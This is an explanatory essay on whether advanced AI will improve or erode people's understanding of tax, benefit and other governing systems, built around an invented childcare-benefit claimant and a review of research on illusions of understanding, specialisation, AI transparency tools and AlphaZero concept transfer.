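# Will advanced AI increase or reduce people's understanding of the systems that govern their lives?

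## What it means to understand a system that governs you

A *governing system* is a body of rules, organisations or software whose decisions shape what a person may do or receive. Examples include a tax code, an agency that pays a housing allowance, the credit market that sets the price of a loan, and an online platform that can suspend a seller's account. Most adults live under dozens of such systems and could explain very few of them. Agencies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort files and make decisions, while the people affected use AI chatbots to work out what an agency's letter means. Writers disagree about whether people will end up understanding these systems better or worse, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because they mean different things by "understanding".

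### Facts, use and understanding

*Understanding* a system means grasping how its parts depend on one another well enough to predict its decisions and say what would change them. This takes more than knowing facts about the system or being able to use it. A taxpayer might know the top rate of income tax and file her return on the tax office's website every year without trouble, but still be unable to say, before she takes a second job, how it will affect her tax bill and why.

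People easily mistake being able to use a system for understanding it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks how it works. That person wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. The paper suggests that people may become overconfident because they replace a hard question (how do the parts produce this behaviour?) with an easier one (can I operate it?). Anyone who has filled in the same benefit form for years could make the same mistake about the benefits system.

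The words "good enough" matter in the definition because, if understanding had to be complete, AI could neither increase nor reduce it. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that explanations are always incomplete, since a complete one would require full knowledge of every variable and condition. Nobody understands a tax code that completely, probably not even the people who drafted it.

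### A benefit that stops

Ines, an invented example, has two children, works part-time, and receives a childcare benefit that pays most of her nursery bill. One month the money does not arrive, and the agency writes to say it has suspended her benefit pending a review. Nobody tells her that software gives every family's file a risk score, an estimate of how likely the claim is to contain an error or fraud, and that the agency stops payment on every file above a cut-off. Ines had changed nurseries twice in a year and had once reported her working hours late, and both raised her score.

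There are at least four things she might understand about this:

- the rule, under which parents who work enough hours may claim and must report any change within a month
- the score, meaning which facts about her raised it, how much each one counted, and what would have kept her under the cut-off
- the reason the rule exists, which is that the legislature wanted to pay for care during working hours only and had trouble with overpayments before it added the duty to report
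- how to appeal, meaning to whom, by what date and with which papers.

Ines can have any of these without the others. She may know the rule without knowing that a score exists. She may also win her appeal while understanding almost nothing, because the nursery sends in its invoices and an official restarts her payments. She would then have *contestability*, a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. She could also understand the score perfectly and find no office that will hear her complaint.

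The score also introduces *opacity*, the degree to which the people who are subject to a system, or who oversee it, cannot follow how it works. An explanation does not always remove it. Suppose a clerk tells Ines that the agency stopped her money because she reported her hours late, when the main reason was that she had changed nurseries twice. Ines will probably believe the clerk because the account is plausible, but it is not a *faithful explanation*, one that reports what actually produced the decision. She will then report her hours on time but change nurseries again, unaware that it matters, and lose the benefit a second time.

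### Whose understanding?

Ines relies on the clerk for a belief she cannot check herself. This kind of reliance, whether on a person or a system, is called *epistemic dependence*, and it is neither unusual nor shameful. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, describes people as getting by on skeletal expectations about how things work, together with an ability to judge and rely on the knowledge of others. According to Keil, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor*, adults have a strong sense of who is likely to know what, and they use it to defer to the relevant experts and to support their own incomplete understanding. Scientists may be similar. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, argues that science works despite the gaps in each scientist's understanding because scientists learn to draw on understanding they do not have themselves.

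Governing systems depend on the same arrangement. In Ines's case, a lawyer at the agency knows the statute, an analyst knows how she built the score, and an experienced caseworker knows which kinds of file tend to trigger false alarms. A judge or a journalist may later piece some of this together. *Collective understanding* is understanding spread across many people and organisations, such as courts, journalists and experts, none of whom has all of it. It is useful only while someone can still find the right people and get answers from them.

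A person has *understanding in principle* of a system when they don't know how it works but could find out by trying. Ines has never read the benefit regulations, but they are public and she could read them in an afternoon. She would be in the same position with the score if the agency published the score's inputs and their weights. If a supplier keeps the formula secret, or if the model is so complex that its own builders cannot explain why it scored her as it did, she cannot find out however long she tries.

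AI could easily raise one of these kinds of understanding while lowering another. Suppose Ines pastes the agency's letter into a chatbot and gets a clear, correct account of the rule and the appeal deadline. Her own understanding has increased. But if the agency lets its experienced caseworkers go that same year because software now handles the files, collective understanding has decreased, and Ines has no way of noticing. Similarly, a chatbot that correctly answers any question about benefit law raises everyone's understanding in principle, but it may also make everyone more willing to learn nothing about the law until their payments stop. Whether AI increases understanding therefore depends on whose understanding is at stake and of which part of the system.

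### How researchers measure it

Knowledge quizzes are the cheapest way to measure understanding. Researchers ask which office does what, or how long a term lasts, and count the correct answers. They can put the same questions to new samples decade after decade, which makes quizzes well suited to tracking trends in civic knowledge. But quizzes test knowledge of facts, so a claimant could score full marks on the benefit agency and still have no idea why it stopped paying her.

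A prediction task comes closer to the definition. The researcher would give Ines the files of twenty families and ask her which ones the agency will stop paying, and what single change would have kept each of those families' payments going. But the researcher has to know the right answers, which for an opaque system requires access the agency may refuse. A participant may also guess well from surface patterns, such as families who move often losing their payments, without knowing why the patterns hold.

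In an explanation task, people have to explain step by step how something works, or show in some other way that they know. Lawson (2006) tested people's knowledge of how a bicycle works and concluded that most people's understanding is "sketchy and shallow". Cycling experts and people who had a real bicycle in front of them made fewer errors, but both groups still made some.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues, based on experiments, that people's sense of how well they understand something often doesn't match how well they actually do. Simply asking people whether they understand a system is therefore not a reliable way to find out.

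### The illusion of explanatory depth

An *illusion of understanding* is the belief that one can explain how something works when one cannot. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the best-known version, the illusion of explanatory depth, in twelve studies published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, including a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They rated their understanding again along the way.

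People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. General overconfidence doesn't fully account for this drop, because Rozenblit and Keil found a much smaller one in similar tests of facts (national capitals) and stories (film plots), and none for procedures. Researchers have since reported the same illusion of understanding in experts and children. For instance, Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied 48 children in each of three school grades, starting with kindergarten.

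The depth of the illusion is less certain. In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) suspected that the first rating and the later ones measured different things. When asked how well they understand a zipper, people may think of what it does and how to work it, and only later learn that the question was about its physical mechanism. So they told some of their 83 students from the start to rate their knowledge of the mechanism. Among these students, the gap between ratings disappeared for a manual air pump, shrank for a zipper, and was quite small for the two together. On this reading, much of the illusion is a confusion between knowing how to use something and understanding how it works. That would make it less a sign of vanity, but it remains a problem for someone like Ines, because no one warns her which kind of understanding she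 will need.

An institution such as a benefit agency also differs from a zipper in that nobody can watch its parts move. Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion most robust where a mechanism is in plain view, so the test on political policies is more relevant here.

In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues asked 198 US residents, recruited online, to rate their understanding of six policies on a 7-point scale. The policies included a flat tax, a single-payer health system and a cap-and-trade scheme for carbon emissions. Participants then explained in detail how two of the policies work and rated themselves again. Their average rating for the policies they explained fell from 3.82 to 3.45. The researchers also measured how extreme people's positions were, using a 7-point scale from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor"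 and scoring each answer from 0 to 3 by its distance from the midpoint. Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. A separate group of 111, who gave their position only after explaining, averaged 1.19.

Their next experiment, with 112 people in the analysis, tested whether any kind of reflection would have the same effect. Some participants explained how a policy works, and others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Only the participants who explained the policy became more moderate, presumably because people can base reasons on values or feelings without knowing how the policy works. In a last experiment, participants received a 20-cent bonus that they could keep, turn down, or give to a group campaigning on the issue. Among those with the strongest initial views, people who had listed reasons were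 more likely to donate than people who had tried to explain the policy.

The finding that explaining a policy moderates people's positions has not held up well. The original shifts in position were small, and some of the key comparisons only just reached statistical significance. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports two preregistered repeats of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and one of the donation experiment, with 343. None of the key effects was statistically significant. Self-rated understanding again fell after people explained the policies, but their positions did not change. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry for *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists one further attempt, by Walker and colleagues in 2023, and marks both this and Crawford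 and Ruscio's as failures. According to the summary FORRT quotes, Walker and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with positions more extreme when people articulated their understanding. There is some evidence that explaining moderates positions on issues people judge by consequences but not on issues where they hold a value sacred, which might explain part of the conflict between these results.

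The fall in self-rated understanding looks much more reliable. Humiston (2023), in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, an MIT thesis, found it again in a much larger sample than earlier studies had used. Humiston expected people who had just discovered their ignorance to be more open to a persuasive argument, but they changed their positions less than the control group did. So people overrate their understanding of policies, and trying to explain a policy lowers their self-rating a little, but this seems to have little effect on their politics.

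For AI, these experiments matter mostly for how understanding is measured. If an agency or a chatbot company asks Ines whether an explanation was helpful, it learns how well she feels she understands, and the experiments give least reason to trust that feeling. AI might also inflate it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. It predicts that illusions of deep understanding will grow as such answers become easier to reach, but offers no measurements of its own to support this.

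### Four positions and four questions

Some writers expect people to understand less, because AI will make the systems around them more complex and take over thinking they used to do themselves. Others expect institutions to become easier to understand, because anyone will be able to ask how a rule works and get an answer that fits their own case. Others fear that AI will run institutions that hardly anyone can follow, leading to *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover. Some think people do not need to understand the systems they live under, as long as those systems work well and somebody can check and correct them.

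These positions rest partly on values, but much of the disagreement is over four factual questions. Has understanding fallen as institutions have grown? If people never understood much, they have less understanding to lose to AI. Do people who ask AI about an institution learn how it works, or do they only get an answer? Will officials and lawyers who have AI write simpler rules, or more complex ones because complexity now takes less effort? And can an agency give someone like Ines a faithful explanation of her score that she can use?

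## The argument that people will understand less

Writers worried about how little people understand of the world they depend on long before anyone built a useful AI system. The case that AI will make this worse starts from their worry and has four steps:

1. Societies solve problems by specialising. They divide work into parts and give each part to people who do little else.
2. Specialisation leaves each person understanding a smaller part of what they depend on.
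3. AI extends specialisation to work that no person does, so for some parts there is no longer a specialist to ask.
4. So people's understanding of the systems that govern them will fall further.

"A smaller part" could mean that a woman knows less than her grandmother did, or that she knows just as much but depends on far more. The argument requires only the second. Ines, the parent in the invented example whose childcare benefit stopped, may know as much as her grandmother did. But she depends on an agency, a risk score and an appeals procedure for help with her nursery bill, where her grandmother might have asked a neighbour to mind the children.

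### The streetcar and the specialist

In his lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber (1917) asked whether his audience knew more about the conditions of their lives than people without modern science did. His answer was "hardly." A streetcar passenger who isn't a physicist, he said, has no idea what makes the car move, and doesn't need to know because he can count on it to run. Someone living without modern technology (a "savage," in the language of Weber's time) knows incomparably more about his tools, and knows which institutions help him get his daily food. Weber also bet that almost every economist in the audience would give a different explanation of why money buys sometimes more and sometimes less.

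Weber gave no evidence for any of this, and he picked an example that favored his claim. He also wrote that the same hunter turned to magic when facing forces he could not explain, so it isn't obvious that the hunter understood a greater share of everything he depended on than modern people do. But the hunter probably did understand more of the part that people had made, which includes governing systems.

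According to Weber, modern people instead have "the knowledge or belief" that they could learn any of these things if they wished. This is close to understanding in principle, except that a belief can be false. A passenger who thinks he could find out how the streetcar works is right, because somebody knows and could teach him.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram (2015), in *The great endarkenment*, is less sure that having somebody to ask helps much. He holds that the division of labour has become deeper and more fluid over the past two centuries, and he calls people "hyperspecializers". According to Schliesser's (2023) summary in *The Great Endarkenment and the Cognitive Division of Labor, Part I*, specialists increasingly cannot understand one another's work and so cannot judge its quality, sometimes even within one discipline. Jargon is partly to blame, but Millgram (2018), in *Are you Serious?*,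 a reply to his critics, describes a deeper cause, which is that specialists absorb different standards of good reasoning. A historian can find an argument circuitous and fragile when a philosopher finds it elegant and compelling, and the philosopher can see only piles of evidence in a case that the historian considers decisive.

In Ines's agency, the lawyer can't judge how well the analyst built the risk score and the analyst can't judge the lawyer's reading of the statute, so each takes the other's work on trust. Schliesser adds that journalists, civil servants and lawyers, whom he calls society's certified generalists, often look out of their depth when they have to deal with a specialist's field in a hurry. These people piece together collective understanding, so if he is right, specialisation weakens that as well as individual understanding. But both philosophers argue from examples,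 many of them academic or artistic, and a benefits office may not have a university's problems. Its lawyer and analyst work on the same files and can at least compare results.

### Work that nobody understands

Weber and Millgram both describe worlds in which somebody still understands each part. In *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement* (2016), the computer scientist Danny Hillis argues that people have now built machines and institutions that behave in ways no one understands. He calls this the Age of Entanglement.

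In one of Hillis's examples, simulated walking machines evolved on a computer called the Connection Machine. The computer varied many designs, kept the ones that did best and repeated this over many generations, so nobody designed how the machines walked. They exploited a rounding error in the computer's arithmetic unit that the programmers did not know existed. Hillis thinks it may be a mistake even to ask what a particular line of an evolved program is for, since nobody put it there for a purpose.

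He makes a similar claim about institutions. A modern corporation coordinates tens of thousands of people, most of whom have never met, and he thinks people now bargain with such institutions as they once did with nature. He contrasts the American Constitution, which fifty-five men wrote in one room, with Wikipedia, which is too large and changes too fast for any contributor to read in full.

Wikipedia also shows that a system's size alone doesn't prove people will understand it less. Although nobody can read all of it, people can read the article they need and look up who changed it. A benefits agency with published rules can likewise be too large for one person to understand in full and still let people look up any rule they need. The rounding error is more worrying because the people in charge were relying on something none of them had noticed.

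People who rely on such answers find out what works without finding out why, which the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, calls running up intellectual debt. Medicine has long done this. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but no one explained how it worked until 1995. When Zittrain was writing, the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, still listed its mechanism as unknown. He thinks machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, is spreading this practice to many fields. Its predictions are good but come with no theory to explain them. A streetcar passenger could ask a physicist how the streetcar works, but Zittrain says no one knows why most machine learning gives the answers it does.

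Zittrain gives three reasons to worry about using systems when nobody ever works out why they work. First, people who don't know why a system works can't tell when it will fail. For example, students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked unchanged, and Google's image software classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Second, answers may accumulate inside companies that are happy with them, away from the academics who would want to work out the theory. The third reason concerns systems that react to each other, which he illustrates with an example that doesn't involve AI.

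In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that an ordinary used book about flies was on sale at Amazon for over $1.7 million. Every day, one seller set his price at 0.9983 times a second seller's, to be slightly cheaper. The second set his at 1.27059 times the first's, apparently because he did not own a copy and would have to buy one. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent each round, to a level neither seller can have wanted.

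Eisen solved the puzzle by watching the prices and doing simple arithmetic. He would have had a much harder time with two learned models, each with thousands of inputs. Suppose Ines's risk score depends partly on a credit rating from a private company's model, and that model uses records of benefit suspensions. A suspension would lower her rating and so raise her risk score, but neither the agency nor the company would see the whole loop. No one could tell her what had happened, even though no one had hidden anything from her.

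### What people stop learning

AI could also reduce people's understanding of systems that can still be fully explained, such as a published tax code. People learn some of what they know about institutions by dealing with them. Suppose Ines sends in a form and the agency returns it. When she phones to complain, the clerk mentions that a second change of nursery always triggers a check. If an AI assistant reported her hours and answered the agency's letters, she wouldn't need to phone and so wouldn't learn about the check.

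Zittrain imagines a future in which insurers, employers and universities all use AI to judge people, and people use their own AIs to find out how to please these institutions. An assistant might advise someone to stay at home today, or to volunteer at an animal shelter instead of a homeless shelter. The person could follow all of this advice and benefit from it without knowing how any of the institutions makes its decisions.

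Institutions can lose understanding in much the same way. The experienced caseworker at Ines's agency learned to recognise false alarms by handling thousands of files. If software takes over the routine ones, new staff will not get that practice. After she retires, the agency will still have its statute and manuals, but perhaps nobody who can explain to a judge why it treats a certain kind of family as it does.

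Several recent papers examine what goes wrong when people hand over their reasoning. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes between beliefs justified because a person grasps the reasons for them, which Hila calls reflective knowledge, and beliefs justified because they come from a reliable source. Societies need both. Commuters can cross a bridge without checking any equations because engineers apply tested standards that some of them can explain and revise. Large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) are good at passing on established knowledge. But if engineers also get their answers from an LLM, society gradually loses the people who could check the conclusions it still relies on.

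On this account, better AI makes the problem worse, because the more often a chatbot is right, the less reason people have to keep thinking. Hila also claims that LLMs cannot have reflective knowledge themselves. That claim is much more contestable, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a caseworker who copies a model's conclusion lacks the reasons for it, however well the model arrived at it.

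Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces judgment, so that people feel they know something without having judged it themselves. A search engine returns documents for the user to compare, while a chatbot returns one fluent answer. If the paper is right, illusions of understanding should become more common. It bases much of this on a description of LLMs as systems that take a random walk through probable words and do not track truth or causes at any scale. Even a reader who doubts that description can accept that people are less likely to check a single smooth answer than ten conflicting documents.

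In the position paper *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) concede that writing and calculating machines often reorganised people's thinking without reducing it. They think generative AI is different because it explains, weighs evidence and makes recommendations, tasks that earlier tools left to people. They worry about delegation without structure, where nobody has decided which judgments people must still make for themselves, rather than about delegation itself.

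Most of this argument is conceptual. Hila reasons from a theory of justification, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues from a comparison of how humans and LLMs reach judgments. Neither relies on measurements of what people understood before and after they began to use AI. The best-tested claim, which Gutoreva and colleagues take from older research on automation, is that people who rely too heavily on automated recommendations become worse at noticing errors and stepping in. This is more relevant to a caseworker who approves suspensions based on a score than to Ines, who supervises nothing. Experiments can settle whether people learn less when a chatbot answers for them, and researchers have begun to run such experiments. The claim that agencies will lose the staff who can explain their practice is still a prediction.

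There is also reason to think people like Ines would lose little. If most claimants never learned much from dealing with the agency, an assistant that does it for them mainly saves them trouble. I find this argument fairly persuasive for claimants.

 It is much weaker for caseworkers and lawyers, who did learn from the work and on whose understanding everyone else relies.

### Could people still find out?

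One could accept Weber's account of the streetcar and still deny that anything important was lost. The passenger knows less than the hunter did, but he can go to a library or ask a physicist. If AI continues this trend, Ines will know less about the benefits system but be able to find out more, especially with a chatbot to ask. The argument would then show that people know less, but not that they have lost the ability to understand these systems.

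This objection succeeds as far as specialisation itself is concerned. Dividing work among more people doesn't stop anyone from finding out how a part of it works, and specialists often discover things that nobody knew before. The objection fails where an institution relies on answers whose reasons nobody has worked out, because nobody can yet teach Ines those reasons. Weber's phrase "knowledge or belief" suggests why she might not notice. Like the passenger who assumes that somebody could explain the streetcar, she will assume that somebody at the agency could explain the score, when in fact nobody there can.

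A defender of the objection can answer that explanations come later, as they did for aspirin. Zittrain proposes ways to speed this up. He wants a public "balance sheet" of the places where society relies on unexplained answers, and he suggests that companies deposit copies of widely used data sets and algorithms where academics can study them. This might work well for medicine. But aspirin stayed the same molecule for the 98 years it took to explain it, while an agency can replace its model every year, and Ines needs the reason before her appeal deadline.

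The loss of understanding in principle therefore depends on how many governing systems come to run on models that nobody can explain. Anyone can read a written tax code, whatever software the tax office uses to send reminders. But losing experienced staff does similar damage without any opaque model, because outsiders can understand much of an agency's practice only as long as someone there can describe it.

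### An AI that can explain every specialism

The barrier Millgram describes is that specialists in different fields cannot understand one another. A chatbot that can put any field's jargon into plain words might seem to remove it.

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2018), in *Resisting the great endarkenment*, had already argued that the barrier was lower than Millgram thought. Outsiders can judge some experts by results, such as whether the car runs or the tooth stops hurting. They can't do this with climate scientists or toxicologists, whose successes take years to show and are hard to separate from other causes. Douglas thinks such experts owe outsiders an explanation of their judgments, and that they can give one if they work at it. Specialists are isolated largely because universities reward narrow work, which universities could change. Schliesser points to other links between fields,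 such as theories that many of them share (game theory, for instance) and the simplified common languages that scientists develop where their fields meet. On this view, a chatbot would only have to do what good experts already do, at lower cost.

Millgram replies that an outsider cannot tell from an explanation whether the work is any good. When he presents a philosophical argument to a bright class and asks for objections, the students keep producing them until he moves on. Some are fatal, some are minor and some are beside the point. Telling them apart takes long experience in philosophy, and without it the students cannot decide whether to rely on the argument, however clearly he has explained it.

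The same would happen to Ines if a chatbot gave her a clear argument that the risk score is unlawful. She could think of three replies the agency might make and have no idea whether any of them would win. She could ask the chatbot to rank them, but then she would be relying on it, instead of the lawyer, for the judgment she wanted to check.

Still, understanding a system takes less than certifying it. Ines needs to predict what the agency will do and know what would change it. She can partly test an explanation of this by its results, as she would test a mechanic. If the chatbot says that reporting a change of nursery in advance prevents a suspension, she and other parents can try it and see. Whether the score is statistically sound or fair is harder for them to test, and is more like a question in toxicology. So an AI that explains every specialism could give claimants much of the understanding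 they need, but judges, legislators and journalists would still face Millgram's barrier, because they have to decide whether the system is any good.

Millgram suggests a different kind of check for them. People could look for trouble across all the fields that use a field's results, instead of trying to certify that field from outside. They should look for what he calls "refractive equilibrium", a condition in which no field concludes that it would do better to rely on different ones. If appeal judges, auditors and nursery managers all keep running into problems with the risk score, that is a reason to investigate it, even though none of them can assess the statistics. AI could help by collecting such complaints faster than any person could. But the check works only while the judges, auditors and managers notice problems independently. If they all ask the same model what to make of the score,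 one mistake in the model can mislead all of them, so their agreement will be very weak evidence about the score.

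## The argument that AI will make institutions easier to understand

Ines could read the benefit regulations in an afternoon. To know how the agency applies them, she would also need to read its guidance to staff and several years of appeal decisions, and work out which paragraphs concern a parent who changes nurseries. Hardly anyone with a job and two children will do that. People who expect AI to make institutions easier to understand think that much of what the public doesn't know about them is already in writing, and that the public has only lacked someone with enough time to read it.

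A large language model can read all of those documents quickly and apply them to one family. Ines can tell a chatbot her hours and her nursery's fees, then ask what would happen if she took a Friday shift or reported the new nursery a week late, whereas a leaflet gives every parent the same account of the rules. Correct answers would tell her what would change the agency's decision, which is part of what understanding requires.

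Some facts about an institution don't appear in any single document. If the agency is far more likely to suspend families who move house, no circular will mention it, but several thousand decision letters might show it. Journalists already find such patterns in public material, but the work is slow and expensive. *Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, gives this cost as one reason why large organisations and state intelligence agencies often know more than everyone else. If AI made the work cheap, the rest of society could catch up a little.

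Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, apply the same idea to a layperson's conversation with a lawyer, doctor or financial broker. They suggest that AI agents could act as "epistemic levelers" by putting jargon into plain words, checking the advice for conflicts of interest and suggesting probing questions. They also want such an agent to state, on request, the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. These are proposals for future agents, and the paper doesn't test them.

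These examples are all professionals whom clients can choose and leave, and who normally answer their clients' questions. Ines cannot take her benefits claim to another agency. An AI agent can translate the suspension letter for her and draft good questions about the risk score, but it can narrow the gap between what she knows and what the agency knows only as far as the agency is willing to reply.

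### Three proposals

Forethought has also described tools meant to make institutions easier to check. Its overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), lists nineteen of them and calls them "just early sketches". Only some parts have early prototypes.

One proposal, *provenance tracing*, would let a reader follow any claim back to the evidence behind it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) outlines software for this in the part of the series on how societies share information. Suppose a newspaper reports that a fifth of suspended families had claimed money they weren't owed. The software would first split the article into single claims and label each one as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It would then follow the citations backwards, perhaps from the newspaper to a press release and then to an internal audit, and guess at links that nobody wrote down. Next it would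 score the sources at each level, checking for circular citations and conflicts of interest. A reader who clicked on the claim might learn that the auditors had looked at 200 files, all with high risk scores, so she couldn't generalize the figure to all suspended families.

Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier to building such a tool today, but a tool that repeatedly applies a language model to its own results can accumulate errors. It would also be most useful once it covered many documents, which makes it hard to start small. Goldhaber makes a related proposal in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, which is to attach records of origin and authorship to documents. Goldhaber is hopeful partly because AI can trace sources even when the records don't follow one precise format.

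*Reliability tracking* would assess a speaker's record rather than individual claims. Software would collect and date an agency's past public statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would check the factual claims against primary sources, compare the predictions with what happened, and record whether and when the agency kept its promises. Each category would get its own rating, and users could see how the tool had reached it. The ratings might show that an agency reports its spending accurately but is often wrong about how soon it will decide appeals.

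Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost anywhere from cents to hundreds of dollars, which is affordable if many readers share the result. A press office could protect its score by saying only dull things or by deleting old promises, so Forethought would also track who deletes statements and who makes interesting ones. Vague statements, such as a promise to decide appeals "promptly", would also be hard to score. Forethought thinks design problems like these can be overcome, but it sees bigger challenges in getting people to care about the ratings and trust them, and in avoiding lawsuits.

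Both tools work with what institutions have already published. *Structured transparency* is meant to reach what they haven't. Drexler's *Security without Dystopia*, whose use of the term Forethought follows, describes controls on information flow that would let people detect real threats without intruding on private life. In Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, the ambitious version for democratic oversight would work roughly like this:

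1. The agency regularly copies its working records into a secure store run by an oversight body or on its behalf, where no person can browse them.
2. Software collects what the agency tells the public, such as press releases, budgets and regulatory filings.
3. An AI system compares the two and marks any mismatch, as well as decisions that broke the agency's own procedures.
4. The system looks further into the marked cases and passes the serious ones to human reviewers.

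If Ines's agency told the public that a caseworker reads every file before payments stop, but its records showed that nobody had opened most of the files, the system would report the mismatch. Her address and income would stay inside the store. In a simpler version, an oversight body would request records much as it does now and use AI to review them. Forethought cites the scandal over the British Post Office's Horizon computer system, which led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions, as an example of the harm caused by late discovery. It believes these prosecutions were avoidable, but comparing records with public claims would have helped only if the records showed that something was wrong.

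Provenance tracing and reliability tracking mainly help people judge whom to believe. Ines could know that the agency breaks its promises about appeals without knowing why her score was high. Structured transparency would add to collective understanding by helping auditors catch false statements. But in the ambitious version no human can see all the records, so the public would have to rely on an AI system's assurance that everything else was in order. That may be much better than relying on the agency's assurance, but it is still epistemic dependence.

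The same document also describes, less prominently, what Forethought calls "charter tech", software that would read an organisation's rules, model who gains power and information under them, and forecast how they will work in practice. This idea is closer to understanding in the full sense. Forethought suggests testing it on groups that change their rules often, such as open-source software projects, by comparing the forecasts with what happens. Few proposals in this area come with such a clear test. Forethought acknowledges that the forecasts would also help anyone looking for a loophole.

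### Brazil's eleven thousand portals

Brazil publishes its public spending records online, and a small pilot called TransparencIA tested whether AI could explain them. Araujo, a civil servant in the treasury of the state of Espírito Santo, describes the pilot in *Can generative AI make public finance truly accessible?*, his summary of research presented in 2025. In 2009, after large corruption scandals, Brazil required all 5,570 of its municipalities to put their spending online in real time. It now has more than 11,000 transparency portals and ranks seventh in the world on the Open Budget Index, ahead of Germany and Canada. But according to Araujo, barely a third of users can make sense of what they find.

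The designers wanted to let people ask about public money through WhatsApp, which Brazilians use far more than email. When researchers tested GPT-3.5, a model from OpenAI, on questions of varying difficulty, it interpreted the question correctly and retrieved the right figures 75 per cent of the time. The team expected the service to cost $2,000 a month for 20,000 users, or ten cents each.

The pilot dates from 2023, and models have improved so much since then that its 75 per cent accuracy is a poor guide to how a chatbot would perform now. Araujo already allows for this by asking who would bear responsibility for the remaining errors if accuracy rose to 95 per cent. He also reports that only 22 per cent of Brazil's state portals keep consistent, reliable data. A better model would not fix that problem, and would still misinform people when it correctly retrieved a wrong figure.

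The researchers also tested the answers rather than people's understanding. A resident who learns from WhatsApp what her town spent on school meals may still be unable to explain why the sum fell or what would raise it. Experiments with voters who consult chatbots come closer to testing that kind of understanding.

A World Bank review of 38 studies, which Araujo cites, found that openness reduces corruption and borrowing costs and improves public services. This complicates his claim that transparency without comprehension achieves little. If openness helps even where most citizens cannot understand the data, a few skilled readers, such as auditors, reporters and lenders, may produce most of the benefit. AI tools for those readers might add more to collective understanding than a chatbot for everyone, and they would need less improvement in reliability because an auditor can check an odd figure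 before acting on it.

### What chess champions learned from AlphaZero

People wrote the words and numbers in published rules and budgets. The previous argument is strongest where an institution relies on a model and nobody has worked out the reasons for the model's outputs. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such reasons from AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind chess program that learned only by playing against itself and plays better than any human.

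Inside AlphaZero, a neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among those numbers, which they wrote as another list, v. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rated lower. They then solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

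Here z⁺ₜ describes the position after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ describes the position at the same point in a weaker line. The condition requires the concept to be at least as present in the preferred line as in the weaker one at every point. The researchers reversed this condition for plans that work by avoiding something. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple.

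This produced many candidates. The researchers kept only concepts that another AI agent could learn from examples and use to play similar positions better. Each concept also had to contain information that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in games between humans. In one example, most strong players would capture with a rook to press the attack against the black king. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage.

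In the human study, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on some of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles of the same kind, and then tried new ones. Each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in total. According to the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44.

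All four players improved, but the numbers are tiny. The smallest gain, from 38 to 44 per cent, is probably a single puzzle, seven out of sixteen instead of six. The study compares each player only with himself, so some of the improvement could come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last round. The preprint also describes a case in which the teaching failed. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

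In this study, an answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is a slightly unfair measure of chess skill, because another move might be nearly as good. But it would be the right measure for a governing system, because Ines needs to predict the risk score whether or not it is sensible. The grandmasters became better at predicting a machine whose reasoning no one had written down.

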